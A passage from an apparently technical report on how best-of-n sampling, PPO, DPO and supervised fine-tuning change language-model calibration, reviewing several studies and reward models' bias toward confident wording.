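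The transformed reward rises with the original one, but it mainly penalises bad responses and does little to distinguish good ones from excellent ones. It is 0 for the best response, −0.69 for a median one and −4.6 for one at the first percentile. It also depends only on how a response ranks among those the reference model might have produced for the same prompt. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these features make the transformed reward harder to exploit. Anil and colleagues extend the equivalence to a broader family of selection rules, including keeping the top K of n samples, each with its own transformation.

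In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch find the distribution that beats the reference model most often at a given KL divergence. This distribution is the RLHF optimum for the reward Q, with weights proportional to exp(cQ), where the constant c sets the divergence. They conclude that best-of-n is "essentially" optimal. Without ties, its win rate is n/(n + 1), and its largest shortfall from the optimum, at n = 2, is less than one percentage point (66.7% against about 67.6%).

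Two methods can have nearly the same win rate but give individual responses different probabilities. At the same divergence from the original model as best-of-4, the optimal win rate is 80.4%, and best-of-4 reaches 80.0%. But the optimal distribution makes the very best responses almost 5 times as likely as before, while best-of-4 makes them at most 4 times as likely. The worst responses keep about 4% of their original probability under the optimal distribution and practically none under best-of-4.

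These equivalences all involve changing the reward. Developers usually give both methods the same reward, and then the two distributions generally differ. Mroueh bounds the distance for rewards between −M and M. If n = e^Δ and π_λ is the tilted optimum whose divergence from the reference model is Δ, with λ in the role of β, then

KL(π^(n) ‖ π_λ) ≤ √(2π) · (M/λ) · (e^(2M/λ) − 1) · e^(−Δ/2)

The final factor, 1/√n, shrinks as n grows, but e^(2M/λ) outweighs it. A reward confined to this range can move the tilted optimum by at most 2M/λ nats, so e^(2M/λ) must be at least n for the divergence to reach log n. The right-hand side is then at least 2.6 nats for n = 4 and at least 41 nats for n = 64, far too large to guarantee that the distributions are similar. Mroueh also cites an asymptotic result in which the distance vanishes as n goes to infinity, but that is of little use for best-of-4.

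### A reward that always prefers answer A

A small example shows how different the two distributions can be. Suppose each question has two possible answers, A and B, and the reward model always scores A higher by the same amount. Best-of-4 returns B only if all four samples are B, so if the reference model gives A with probability p, best-of-4 gives A with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴.

Best-of-4 raises the probability of A from 0.7 to 0.992, which multiplies its odds by about 52.5. A tilt with β chosen to match this result also multiplies the odds by about 52.5 on every other question.

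| Reference probability of A | Best-of-4 | Factor by which best-of-4 multiplies the odds | Tilt that multiplies the odds by 52.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.992 | 52.5 | 0.992 |
| 0.3 | 0.760 | 7.4 | 0.957 |
| 0.1 | 0.344 | 4.7 | 0.854 |

The two methods give the same probabilities on the first question by construction, but they differ more as the reference probability of A falls. When that probability is 0.1, best-of-4 still returns B most of the time, while the tilted optimum returns A 85% of the time. The KL divergence between the two is then 0.67 nats, about as large as the divergence between best-of-4 and the reference model when there are no ties.

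The limit on best-of-n explains the gap. Best-of-4 can raise a probability of 0.1 to at most 0.4, whatever the reward, while the tilt multiplies it by 8.5, to about 0.85. At 0.3 the limit is 1.2, which doesn't constrain a probability. Best-of-4 is still restricted, though less severely, because 24% of the time none of the four draws is A and the reward model can't select it. Exact rejection sampling avoids this by drawing until it accepts an answer. It always accepts A and accepts B once in 52.5 tries on average, so it needs an average of 1.4 draws when A's reference probability is 0.7 and 8.5 when it is 0.1.

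Matching at 0.7 was arbitrary. If we matched best-of-4 at 0.1 instead, the tilt would multiply the odds by 4.7 and raise probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.669 and 0.917, both lower than under best-of-4. So neither method is always more extreme. Whatever the value of β, best-of-n moves the odds further when the reward model prefers an already common answer than when it prefers a rare one. Experiments usually match the methods on average KL divergence, which would put β between the values that match at 0.1 and 0.7 if the questions varied.

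If the reward model scores a false answer highest and the reference model rarely gives that answer, best-of-4 limits the damage to calibration, while the strong tilt doesn't. But if the highest-scoring answer is true, the same limit stops best-of-4 from correcting the reference model's mistake.

### Three rewards applied to a calibrated model

Whether a change in the answer probabilities harms calibration depends on how the reward relates to the truth. For example, a reference model is calibrated on a large set of two-answer questions if it gives one answer 70% of the time on each question and that answer is right on 70% of the questions. We can apply best-of-4 to this model with different reward models to compare the effects on calibration.

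The first reward has the same distribution of scores for every answer, as a reward for formatting or tone might. The winning response is then as likely to give each answer as a random sample is, so confidence and accuracy both stay at 0.7. They also stay at 0.7 under the tilted optimum. However, a reward can favour an answer without scoring it directly. If it favours long responses and the model writes more when arguing for "yes", selection will favour "yes".

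A reward that increases with plausibility is always higher for the more common answer. The model's confidence in that answer rises to 99.2%, but the answer is still right on only 70% of the questions, so the model is overconfident by 29 percentage points.

If the reward always scores right answers above wrong ones, best-of-4 returns the right answer whenever it is among the four samples. The probability of the right answer rises from 0.7 to 0.992 on 70% of the questions and from 0.3 to 0.760 on the rest. The right answer is then the most common one on every question, so accuracy measured on the most common answer is 100%. Mean confidence is 0.7 × 0.992 + 0.3 × 0.760 = 0.922, so the system is underconfident. This underconfidence is mild and shrinks as n grows. With best-of-16, mean confidence would be 0.999. Under the plausibility reward, a larger n also moves confidence closer to 1, but accuracy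 doesn't rise to match.

Actual reward models fall between these cases. Suppose one scores the right answer higher on 80% of questions, regardless of which answer is more likely under the reference model. The higher-scoring answer becomes the more common one on every question, so accuracy is 80%.

| Reward | Accuracy of the most common answer | Mean confidence, best-of-4 | Mean confidence, tilt of 52.5 |
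|---|---|---|---|
| Blind to the answer | 70% | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Follows plausibility | 70% | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Right on 80% of questions | 80% | 0.904 | 0.979 |
| Knows the truth | 100% | 0.922 | 0.982 |

Under both methods, the imperfect reward model makes answers more accurate but worsens calibration. The gap between average confidence and accuracy is 10 points with best-of-4 and 18 points with the tilt. The gap would close only if the reward model were right on about 91% of questions with best-of-4, or 98% with the tilt. Even then calibration would be imperfect, because overconfidence in some answers would offset underconfidence in others. With best-of-4, answers given at 0.992 confidence would be right 96% of the time, and those given at 0.760 would be right 82% of the time.

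The probability a model gives a response can help indicate whether the response is correct. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block et al., 2024) used the model's own log-probability for a response as the reward. Across seven models and six tasks, best-of-50 with this reward often gave more accurate answers than greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. On a set of maths problems, one model's correct solutions were noticeably more probable than its incorrect ones.

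In the 70% example, such a gain comes with a loss of calibration. A single reference sample is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. With best-of-4 and the plausibility reward, a single reply is right about 70% of the time, because the system almost always gives the answer that is more likely to be right. But the replies agree 99% of the time, so a user who asks repeatedly and takes agreement as a sign of certainty is misled.

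### When one temperature undoes the change

The plausibility reward has a special case in which the lost calibration is fully recoverable. There is some reason to think that reward models contain a component of this kind. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that annotators systematically favour familiar text, and checks this "typicality bias" on preference datasets. A simple way to represent it is a reward that rises with the reference model's log-probability:

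r(y) = α · log π_ref(y), with α > 0

Then exp(r/β) is π_ref raised to the power α/β, and the reward-tilted optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β)

Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales. Setting T = 1 + α/β cancels the optimum's exponent and restores the reference distribution exactly, so if the reference model was calibrated, the temperature-adjusted model is too. If α and β are equal, the optimum squares the probabilities before rescaling. With two possible answers, a reference probability of 0.6 becomes 0.692, 0.7 becomes 0.845 and 0.9 becomes 0.988, and a temperature of 2 restores the original values. Jiao and colleagues derive the power 1 + 1/β in an idealised case where the reference model already matches the distribution of human preferences, and as the batch grows, soft best-of-n approaches the same distribution.

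Most rewards also respond to content. If r(y) = s(y) + α log π_ref(y), the same temperature leaves

π_ref(y) · exp(s(y)/(α + β))

up to rescaling. The effect of familiarity is gone, but a weaker tilt towards high values of s remains. Rescaling greatly improved the calibration of the RLHF model that Kadavath and colleagues tested, as one would expect if familiarity had caused most of the distortion, but that result alone can't identify the cause.

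The calculation also assumes that the temperature acts on whole responses. Huang and colleagues distinguish this kind of sharpening from the usual practice of applying a temperature to each token. The two give the same result when the answer is a single letter, but not in general. Suppose a response starts with X 60% of the time and with Y 40% of the time. X has two equally likely continuations and Y has only one, so the three complete responses have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Squaring and rescaling these lowers the probability of starting with X to 0.53, because the most probable response starts with Y. Squaring and rescaling the first-token probabilities instead would raise it to 0.69. Applying a temperature of 2 to the first token of the tilted model lowers the probability of X from 0.53 to 0.51 and so doesn't restore the original 0.60.

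Best-of-n with the same reward doesn't produce a power of π_ref, even for single-letter answers. It depends only on how the reward ranks the responses, so every positive α gives the same result. With two possible answers, best-of-4 raises the probability of the more common one from p to 1 − (1 − p)⁴. The temperature needed to undo this change is the log-odds after selection divided by the log-odds before, and it varies from question to question.

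| Reference probability of the more common answer | Best-of-4 | Temperature needed to restore it | Result with T = 5.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9744 | 8.98 | 0.655 |
| 0.7 | 0.9919 | 5.67 | 0.700 |
| 0.9 | 0.9999 | 4.19 | 0.835 |

The required temperature approaches 4, the number of samples, as p approaches 1. It grows without limit as p approaches 0.5, because even a tiny lead makes an answer the reward model's favourite and raises its probability to about 94%. No single temperature therefore corrects every question. If the reference model was calibrated, T = 5.67 leaves the model slightly overconfident on questions where p is 0.6 and underconfident where p is 0.9, though its calibration on both is far better than before rescaling.

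Even this partial repair is hard to apply to a best-of-n system if its answer probabilities have to be estimated from repeated runs. If an answer's true probability is 0.9999, 50 runs will almost certainly all return that answer. The estimated confidence is then 100%, and no temperature can lower it.

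## Calibration measured after RLHF

Researchers who write that RLHF harms calibration usually cite two plots in OpenAI's GPT-4 report. Both plots use the same subset of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI took the log-probability that the model gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D, grouped the options into bins by confidence, and plotted how often the options in each bin were right. The pre-trained model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but according to the caption, post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

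The loss of calibration probably came from a change in the model's probabilities rather than in how many questions it could answer. OpenAI found that the pre-trained and RLHF models did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions of the exams it tested. However, calibration was measured on a subset of MMLU, not on those exams, and RLHF did improve accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test with statistically appealing wrong options. The pre-trained GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on that test, but the RLHF model was much better.

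The plots include all four options for every question, which affects the measured expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a model always puts 97% on one option and 1% on each of the others, and its top option is right 70% of the time. The gap for the top option is 27 percentage points. Each of the other options is right 10% of the time on average, so its gap is 9 points. The ECE over all four options is (0.27 + 3 × 0.09) / 4 = 0.135, half the ECE for the top option alone. ECEs from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless they count the same options.

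The larger problem is that the two plots measure the combined effect of everything OpenAI did after pre-training, because they show no intermediate models. OpenAI withheld the details of its RLHF, but its discussion of safety mentions two further ingredients. One is extra supervised fine-tuning data for areas that OpenAI wanted to improve. The other is a set of rule-based reward models, which are GPT-4 classifiers that grade a reply against a written rubric and add to the reward when, for example, the model refuses a harmful request in the right style.

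### One temperature for three evaluations

Kadavath and colleagues found that setting the temperature to 2.5 was enough to largely fix their RLHF model's calibration on all three evaluations.

Suppose the RLHF model gives the four options probabilities of 88.3%, 7.0%, 3.4% and 1.2%. A temperature of 2.5 changes these to about 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%. The order of the options stays the same, so the model's top answer and accuracy don't change, but its confidence in that answer falls.

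Kadavath and colleagues plotted whole calibration curves, and after the temperature was raised these lay close to the diagonal. Answers with higher confidence were still right more often, and by about the right amount. This is better evidence that the original information survived RLHF than a match between average confidence and average accuracy. Raising the temperature flattens any distribution, so some temperature will nearly always make those averages match for an overconfident model. Even a model that could no longer tell which questions are hard could pass that test by giving every answer 60% and being right 60% of the time. RLHF had apparently pushed the probabilities towards 0 and 1 without destroying the differences between questions the model was likely to get right and those it wasn't.

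The same temperature worked for all three evaluations. Each would have needed its own if RLHF had sharpened the model's probabilities much more on some subjects than on others. The researchers noted a similar result in earlier tests of gender bias, where RLHF models scored very similarly to an ordinary language model at a lower temperature. As derived above, a reward that favours familiar text would produce this uniform sharpening at the optimum, with α equal to 1.5β. But that derivation covers only prompts that the reward model scores, so the sharpening must have spread to exam questions through the shared weights.

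Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment, and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. For example, suppose the original model gave its top answer 70% on two-answer questions in history and maths, and was right 70% of the time in both subjects. Training then raises the probabilities to the power 1.5 in history and to the power 4 in maths, and rescales them. The top answers now get 78% in history and 97% in maths. A temperature of 2.5 lowers these to 62% and 80%, so the model is underconfident in history and still overconfident in maths. If training also reverses the order of the options on some questions, no temperature can restore the original order.

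### What supervised fine-tuning had already done

Unlike these two comparisons, the one by Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* includes a model from just before reinforcement learning. They started with LLaMA-7B, a pre-trained model from Meta, fine-tuned it on instructions, and then ran PPO on the result. At each stage they tested the model on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions.

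Instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and responses, generally made calibration worse, by an amount that depended on the data. The Alpaca dataset has 52,000 pairs that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples. The other dataset consisted of 11,000 English exchanges from OpenAssistant, a collection written by volunteers. With equal amounts of data, direct fine-tuning on Alpaca did the most harm. On MMLU, the OpenAssistant model was better calibrated than LLaMA after one pass through the data, but its calibration deteriorated quickly on later passes. Accuracy stayed roughly stable, so it was mainly confidence that changed.

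Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca harmed calibration more than OpenAssistant because its responses are more alike. When they plotted the responses by meaning, Alpaca's formed dense clusters, while OpenAssistant's were more evenly spread. They describe this explanation as mostly intuition, and comparing two datasets can't settle it because they differ in other ways too. There is better evidence that repeated passes over the training data harm calibration, since it worsened with longer training in almost all of their instruction-tuning experiments.

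The PPO models did not have significantly higher ECE than the model trained for three passes on Alpaca on any of the three tasks, and their ECE didn't rise as PPO continued. This surprised the researchers, and it contradicts the usual reading of the GPT-4 plots.

Comparing a model's calibration only after pre-training and after RLHF doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of supervised fine-tuning. For example, a hypothetical model might have an ECE of 0.02 after pre-training and 0.11 after RLHF. If the ECE was already 0.10 after supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning added only 0.01. If it was 0.03, reinforcement learning added 0.08.

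Best-of-n and PPO both normally start from the supervised fine-tuned model, so only changes in calibration after supervised fine-tuning matter when choosing between them. Using best-of-n instead of PPO doesn't restore any calibration lost during supervised fine-tuning.

But the experiment is stronger evidence that supervised fine-tuning harms calibration than that PPO does not. Zhu and colleagues ran PPO with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. When they used LoRA for instruction tuning, it prevented most of the damage. Further passes often raised the ECE by only about 0.001, while ordinary fine-tuning made it visibly worse. So LoRA may be the reason that PPO did so little damage. Testing this would require running PPO on all the weights, or comparing PPO with LoRA to supervised fine-tuning with LoRA from the same starting point.

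The PPO run may also have changed the model too little to affect its calibration much. Zhu and colleagues report neither the increase in reward nor the KL divergence from the starting model. They also used GPT-4, rather than people, to rank the responses that trained the reward model. This matters little for the algorithm, but GPT-4's rankings may favor different qualities than human rankings would.

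### Open questions and sampled answers

The evidence so far concerns the probabilities of single tokens, but Nakkiran and colleagues measured the calibration of whole answers. They sampled 50 responses to each question and used the share that agreed as the model's confidence. They ran over 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Two datasets contain maths problems (GSM8K at grade-school level and OpenMathInstruct-2 mostly at competition level), and two contain factual questions (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). They asked the models to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for maths, after step-by-step reasoning.

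Nearly all pre-trained models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they used one word or a sentence. Many of the "instruct" versions, which developers have trained further to follow instructions, were not, typically because they were overconfident. Size made little difference, and among pre-trained models answering directly, the more accurate ones were no better calibrated than the rest. However, Zhu and colleagues measured single-token confidence and found that larger models in one pre-trained family had a lower ECE on MMLU, even though all of them barely beat random guessing.

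Like the GPT-4 plots, the wide survey doesn't separate the effects of different training stages, because it evaluates released models and most of the instruct models went through several stages. Comparing the sizes of their calibration errors also requires care, because a model's accuracy limits how overconfident it can be. A model that gives the same answer in all 50 samples has a confidence of 100%, so the largest possible gap from overconfidence is one minus its accuracy, which is 60 points for a model with 40% accuracy but only 10 points for one with 90%. Apart from this limit, Nakkiran and colleagues saw little relation between accuracy and calibration error among the overconfident models.

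Step-by-step reasoning can change calibration without further training. When pre-trained models reasoned through maths problems before answering, they became underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest majority. If 30 of 50 solutions reach the right answer, for example, the confidence is only 60% even though the most common answer is right. Instruct models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder maths problems.

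This complicates comparisons between pre-trained and instruct models, because some instruct models reason even when the prompt asks for a short answer. Without a correction, this difference in style would look like an effect of training. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore discarded maths answers that were meant to be short but ran to more than about 15 characters before the first line break. The wording of an exam can also affect measured calibration. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above", even their largest pre-trained model became much less calibrated, because it was biased against choosing that option.

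Nakkiran and colleagues explain the effect of reasoning on calibration by how well a model can predict its own answers. Their theory implies that a pre-trained model should be calibrated when it can tell from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. To test this on GSM8K, they took pre-trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes and, for each of the three response styles, trained a small LoRA adapter to produce the model's usual answers without any reasoning. The models were well calibrated where the adapter came close to their own distribution of answers and poorly calibrated where it did badly, which was mostly with step-by-step reasoning. Post-training is therefore not necessarily the cause of a miscalibrated answer distribution, since pre-trained models have the same problem when they have to work an answer out.

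### Preference training without a policy gradient

In the same survey, Nakkiran and colleagues tested Mistral-7B at three stages of training: after pre-training, after supervised fine-tuning on instructions, and after direct preference optimisation (DPO). The model was significantly miscalibrated after DPO and better calibrated at the two earlier stages.

DPO isn't a policy-gradient method. It trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses, and raises the probability of the preferred ones relative to the rejected ones, measured against the reference model. It doesn't sample from the model during training or use a critic. The Mistral comparison therefore shows that a model can lose calibration during preference training without a policy-gradient algorithm.

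On supervised fine-tuning, though, the Mistral result seems to conflict with the LLaMA result, where that stage caused most of the loss of calibration. The studies don't contradict each other directly, because they differ in their models, instruction data and definitions of confidence. The OpenAssistant result also suggests that training length explains part of the conflict, since a model can be well calibrated after one pass through a dataset and poorly calibrated after three. Nakkiran and colleagues similarly argue that image classifiers are sometimes badly overconfident because developers often keep training them after the loss on new data has begun to rise, whereas developers of language models watch that loss closely and stop. Several passes over a small instruction dataset may overtrain a language model in the same way.

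Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, report exact numbers for more models. They tested Vicuna-7B and DPO-trained versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mistral. They instructed each model to answer with a single letter, rescaled the probabilities of A to D to sum to 1, and took the largest as the confidence. The main test set had 2,000 questions from MMLU, a medical exam dataset and OpenBookQA. They then tried to improve calibration in two ways. The first was to choose the temperature that minimised the ECE. The second, which they call calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the model on 3,000 questions from the same sources to raise the probability of the correct letter.

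| Model | ECE before repair | With temperature | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B (DPO) | 0.1953 | 0.1126 | 0.0239 |
| OLMo 2-7B (DPO) | 0.1555 | 0.0665 | 0.0544 |
| Mistral-7B (DPO) | 0.2010 | 0.0802 | 0.0651 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.1422 | 0.0598 | 0.0379 |

Xiao and colleagues list Vicuna as a model aligned with RLHF, but most descriptions present it as a supervised model, fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations that users shared. If so, its ECE of 0.14 is another example of poor calibration after supervised fine-tuning alone, and isn't evidence about reinforcement learning.

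The temperature removed between 42% and 60% of the error, a less complete correction than the plots by Kadavath and colleagues suggest. It also transferred unevenly to ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions not used to fit it, cutting Vicuna's ECE from 0.0852 to 0.0224 but OLMo's only from 0.1325 to 0.1160. Evidently, one cannot count on a single temperature to work everywhere after preference training. It is unclear whether this is because of DPO, the newer models or the choice of questions.

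Fine-tuning calibrated all four models better than temperature scaling did on the main test set. On ARC-Challenge, it did much better for OLMo and Mistral, slightly worse for Llama and somewhat worse for Vicuna. But we can't use the fine-tuning results to judge what the models had retained, because fine-tuning trains them on thousands of correct answers. Temperature scaling adds only one number, so whatever it recovers must already have been in the probabilities.

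The repair is itself supervised fine-tuning, the step that did most of the harm to LLaMA, but the data differed. Zhu and colleagues trained on general instructions and then tested on exam questions, while Xiao and colleagues trained on exam questions with verified answers and tested on more of the same kind. So whether supervised fine-tuning harms calibration depends on the training data.

The repair also preserved most of the benefits of preference training. GPT-4 compared the repaired models' replies to general prompts with those of the original versions, and preferred the repaired version 46% to 62% of the time, depending on the model. Accuracy on the main test set rose by 1 to 4 points. Xiao and colleagues' theory sets a threshold at the highest accuracy a perfectly calibrated model can reach. A model below the threshold can become calibrated without losing accuracy, and they conclude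 that preference-trained models are typically below it. When they trained with a different loss that also covered the text of the questions, the Llama model's accuracy rose to 83% but its ECE was 0.0897, which they attribute to crossing the threshold.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the loss of calibration to preference collapse, in which a model favours one response of a pair more strongly than people do. They argue that the same tendency affects how the model chooses among answer letters in a multiple-choice exam. The overconfidence they measured fits that account, but their recalibration experiments start from models that were already aligned, so they don't test whether the preference pairs caused it. For the Llama model, they also plot the ECE after pre-training, after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO. The plot can show at which stage calibration changed, but not whether preference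 collapse caused the change.

Xiao and colleagues' sample can't support their claim that poor calibration is a universal issue across aligned models. They chose these four models partly because the models were notably badly calibrated, and passed over the official Llama-3.1-8B, which was decently calibrated in their tests and whose developers don't clearly separate the stages of training. The figures of 0.14 to 0.20 show how bad calibration can be after alignment, but they don't establish how bad it usually is.

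### Which stage each comparison isolates

The comparisons fall into two groups, depending on whether they include the model from just before preference training.

| Study | What it compares | Method in the preference stage | Stage it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 before and after post-training | RLHF, algorithm not described | None: all post-training together |
| Kadavath and colleagues | An RLHF model before and after rescaling | Policy gradient | None: tests a repair |
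| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B at three stages | Policy gradient (PPO with LoRA) | Instruction tuning and PPO separately |
| Nakkiran and colleagues, wide survey | Pre-trained and instruct models | Varies by model | Mostly none: all post-training together |
| Nakkiran and colleagues, Mistral-7B | The same model at three stages | DPO | Supervised fine-tuning and DPO separately |
| Xiao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | The same model at three stages and after repair | DPO | Supervised fine-tuning and DPO separately |
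| Xiao and colleagues, other three models | Aligned models before and after repair | DPO in two of three | None: tests a repair |

Three of these experiments isolate the preference stage, but only the one with LLaMA-7B used a policy gradient. PPO did little further harm to that model's calibration, while DPO did a lot of harm to Mistral-7B's. These results are not enough to rank the two methods, because the experiments measured different kinds of confidence on different questions. The LLaMA experiment also used LoRA and began PPO with a model that was already miscalibrated, whereas the Mistral experiment began DPO with a fairly well-calibrated one.

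Even a perfect comparison of a model before and after PPO would not answer the report's main question, because it could not separate the effect of the reward from that of the optimiser. Suppose the ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.11 on questions that the reward model scored. The reward might favour plausible answers so strongly that exact rejection sampling from the unchanged model would also give 0.11. If rejection sampling gave 0.04 instead, most of the increase would come from the way PPO trains the model. Replacing PPO with DPO would not separate the two effects, since DPO has no separate reward model and learns from a fixed set of responses. Separating them requires a comparison that keeps the reference model, the reward and the questions the same and changes only how the reward is used.

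## Stated confidence and reward models that favour confident wording

Stated confidence, such as "I'm 90% sure", is part of the text that a reward model scores, unlike the letter probabilities and agreement between samples used in the measurements so far. Such wording can raise or lower a reply's score, and PPO and best-of-n both favour replies with higher scores. If a reward model gives higher scores to confident wording, either method could therefore make replies overconfident.

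### How researchers elicit and score stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) instructed models to answer a question and then rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Software reads the number after "Confidence:", divides it by ten, and computes the ECE as before.

They also report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The AUC depends only on the order of the confidence values. Suppose a model is right half the time, and gives a confidence of 9 with every right answer and 8 with every wrong one. Its AUC is a perfect 1, but its ECE is 0.45. If it gives 5 every time instead, its ECE is zero and its AUC is 0.5.

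A model's stated confidence is sampled text, which is one reason it can be wrong when the token probabilities are right. A model can put 55% on B, answer B and then write "Confidence: 9". Pre-training calibrates the probability of the token "9" to how often people write "9" in such a context, which needn't match how often B is right. But in instruction-tuned models, stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than the raw probabilities, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

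*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the overconfidence to a small group of components inside the network that produce high confidence whether or not the answer is correct. Adjusting only ten of them greatly improved calibration. But the paper studied only instruction-tuned models and didn't compare them with their earlier stages, so it doesn't show where those components come from.

### The bias in reward models and in human comparisons

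Leng and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench, a dataset that pairs each prompt with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") response. They added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the responses, drawing the number at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of the same response differed only in this line, the reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the response was chosen or rejected. Every reward model they tried had this bias, though to different degrees. The bias was weaker when they removed the instructions explaining the confidence scale.

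They also added a line stating low confidence to the chosen response and one stating high confidence to the rejected response. The rejected response then won substantially more often than it did without these lines, so stated confidence can outweigh a real difference in quality.

A rejected response can still be correct, however. One in the modified dataset sensibly explains how to clean a car inside and out, then gives "Confidence: 2". That number is too low for the answer, so penalising it is consistent with taking correctness into account. Showing that reward models favour high confidence in worse responses therefore doesn't quite show that they favour it in false ones.

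The bias also appears with ordinary wording. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, used an OpenAssistant reward model to score phrasings such as "I think it's" in answers to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89 gap between plain statements and hedges predicts that people would prefer the plain version 99.7% of the time.

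The comparison data behind that reward model are much less one-sided. The annotators disfavoured hedging but did not favour expressions of certainty. Zhou and colleagues found hedges in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. In pairwise comparisons, annotators preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts that expressed certainty. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in preferred ones (2.72%).

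*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), by contrast, reports that annotators prefer more assertive outputs and that assertiveness distorts their judgement of errors. The two findings may be compatible, since a text can be assertive because it contains no hedges, and readers seem to treat unhedged text as assertive. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people who saw the start of a reply to a hard trivia question relied on it nearly 90% of the time when it was a plain statement, about as often as when it expressed certainty. When the reply hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. So a reward that only penalises hedges still makes replies sound confident.

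The reward model preferred confident wording much more strongly than the annotators did, which is harder to explain. The texts that annotators compared differed in many ways besides hedging, which diluted its effect, whereas the test of the reward model varied only the phrasing. Annotators also can't often have taught reward models directly to favour high numerical confidence scores, because the training data generally lack such scores, as Leng and colleagues note. The reward models must have extended a preference they learned from other features of the text.

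### Stated confidence before and after PPO

If the reward favours confident wording, training on it should make models sound more confident. Zhou and colleagues found this in the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families, where the RLHF models expressed certainty more often than they hedged, while the earlier versions hedged more often. But PPO can also make answers more accurate, so sounding more confident doesn't always mean worse calibration.

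Leng and colleagues measured both. They started with supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B and tested them on six datasets, asking for answers either with or without step-by-step reasoning. They conclude that PPO made calibration worse, but their Llama3-8B results mostly contradict this. ECE fell in nine of the twelve combinations of dataset and answer style, while AUC rose in six and fell in six. The Mistral-7B results fit the conclusion better. Without step-by-step reasoning, ECE rose on five of the six datasets, though never by more than 0.017, and AUC fell on four. With step-by-step reasoning, ECE fell on CommonsenseQA, object counting and professional knowledge, and barely changed on GSM8K and SciQ. The training settings may explain why Mistral changed so little, since its step size was a fifth of Llama's and its KL penalty started five times as high.

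The ECEs for Llama3-8B with bare answers show the pattern:

| Dataset | Supervised | PPO | PPO with confidence prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| SciQ | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
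| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

The ordinary PPO run couldn't test the reward model's bias directly, because none of its training prompts asked for a confidence number. In the run with confidence prompts, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for one, and the same biased reward model scored the replies. After that run, Llama's ECE was higher than the supervised model's in nine of the twelve combinations, and its AUC was lower in eleven.

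Adding accuracy to ECE gives an estimate of the average stated confidence, provided the model isn't underconfident in any bin. On CommonsenseQA, this estimate is about 93% for the supervised model, 94% after ordinary PPO and 99.7% after PPO with confidence prompts. The last model must have given a confidence score of 10 almost every time. Accuracy rose from 72% to 76% under ordinary PPO, which is why ECE fell even though confidence increased slightly. In all twelve combinations, estimated confidence is higher after ordinary PPO than for the supervised model.

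Leng and colleagues proposed two repairs, neither of which needs an answer key. PPO-M changes the reward model. It trains the model further on copies of the same response with high and low confidence, using the loss

−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. This raises the score for high confidence after chosen responses and for low confidence after rejected ones.

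PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. The software deletes the confidence number, scores the rest of the response and then adjusts the score:

r = r̂ + 2 · (r̂ − Δ) · (s − 0.5)

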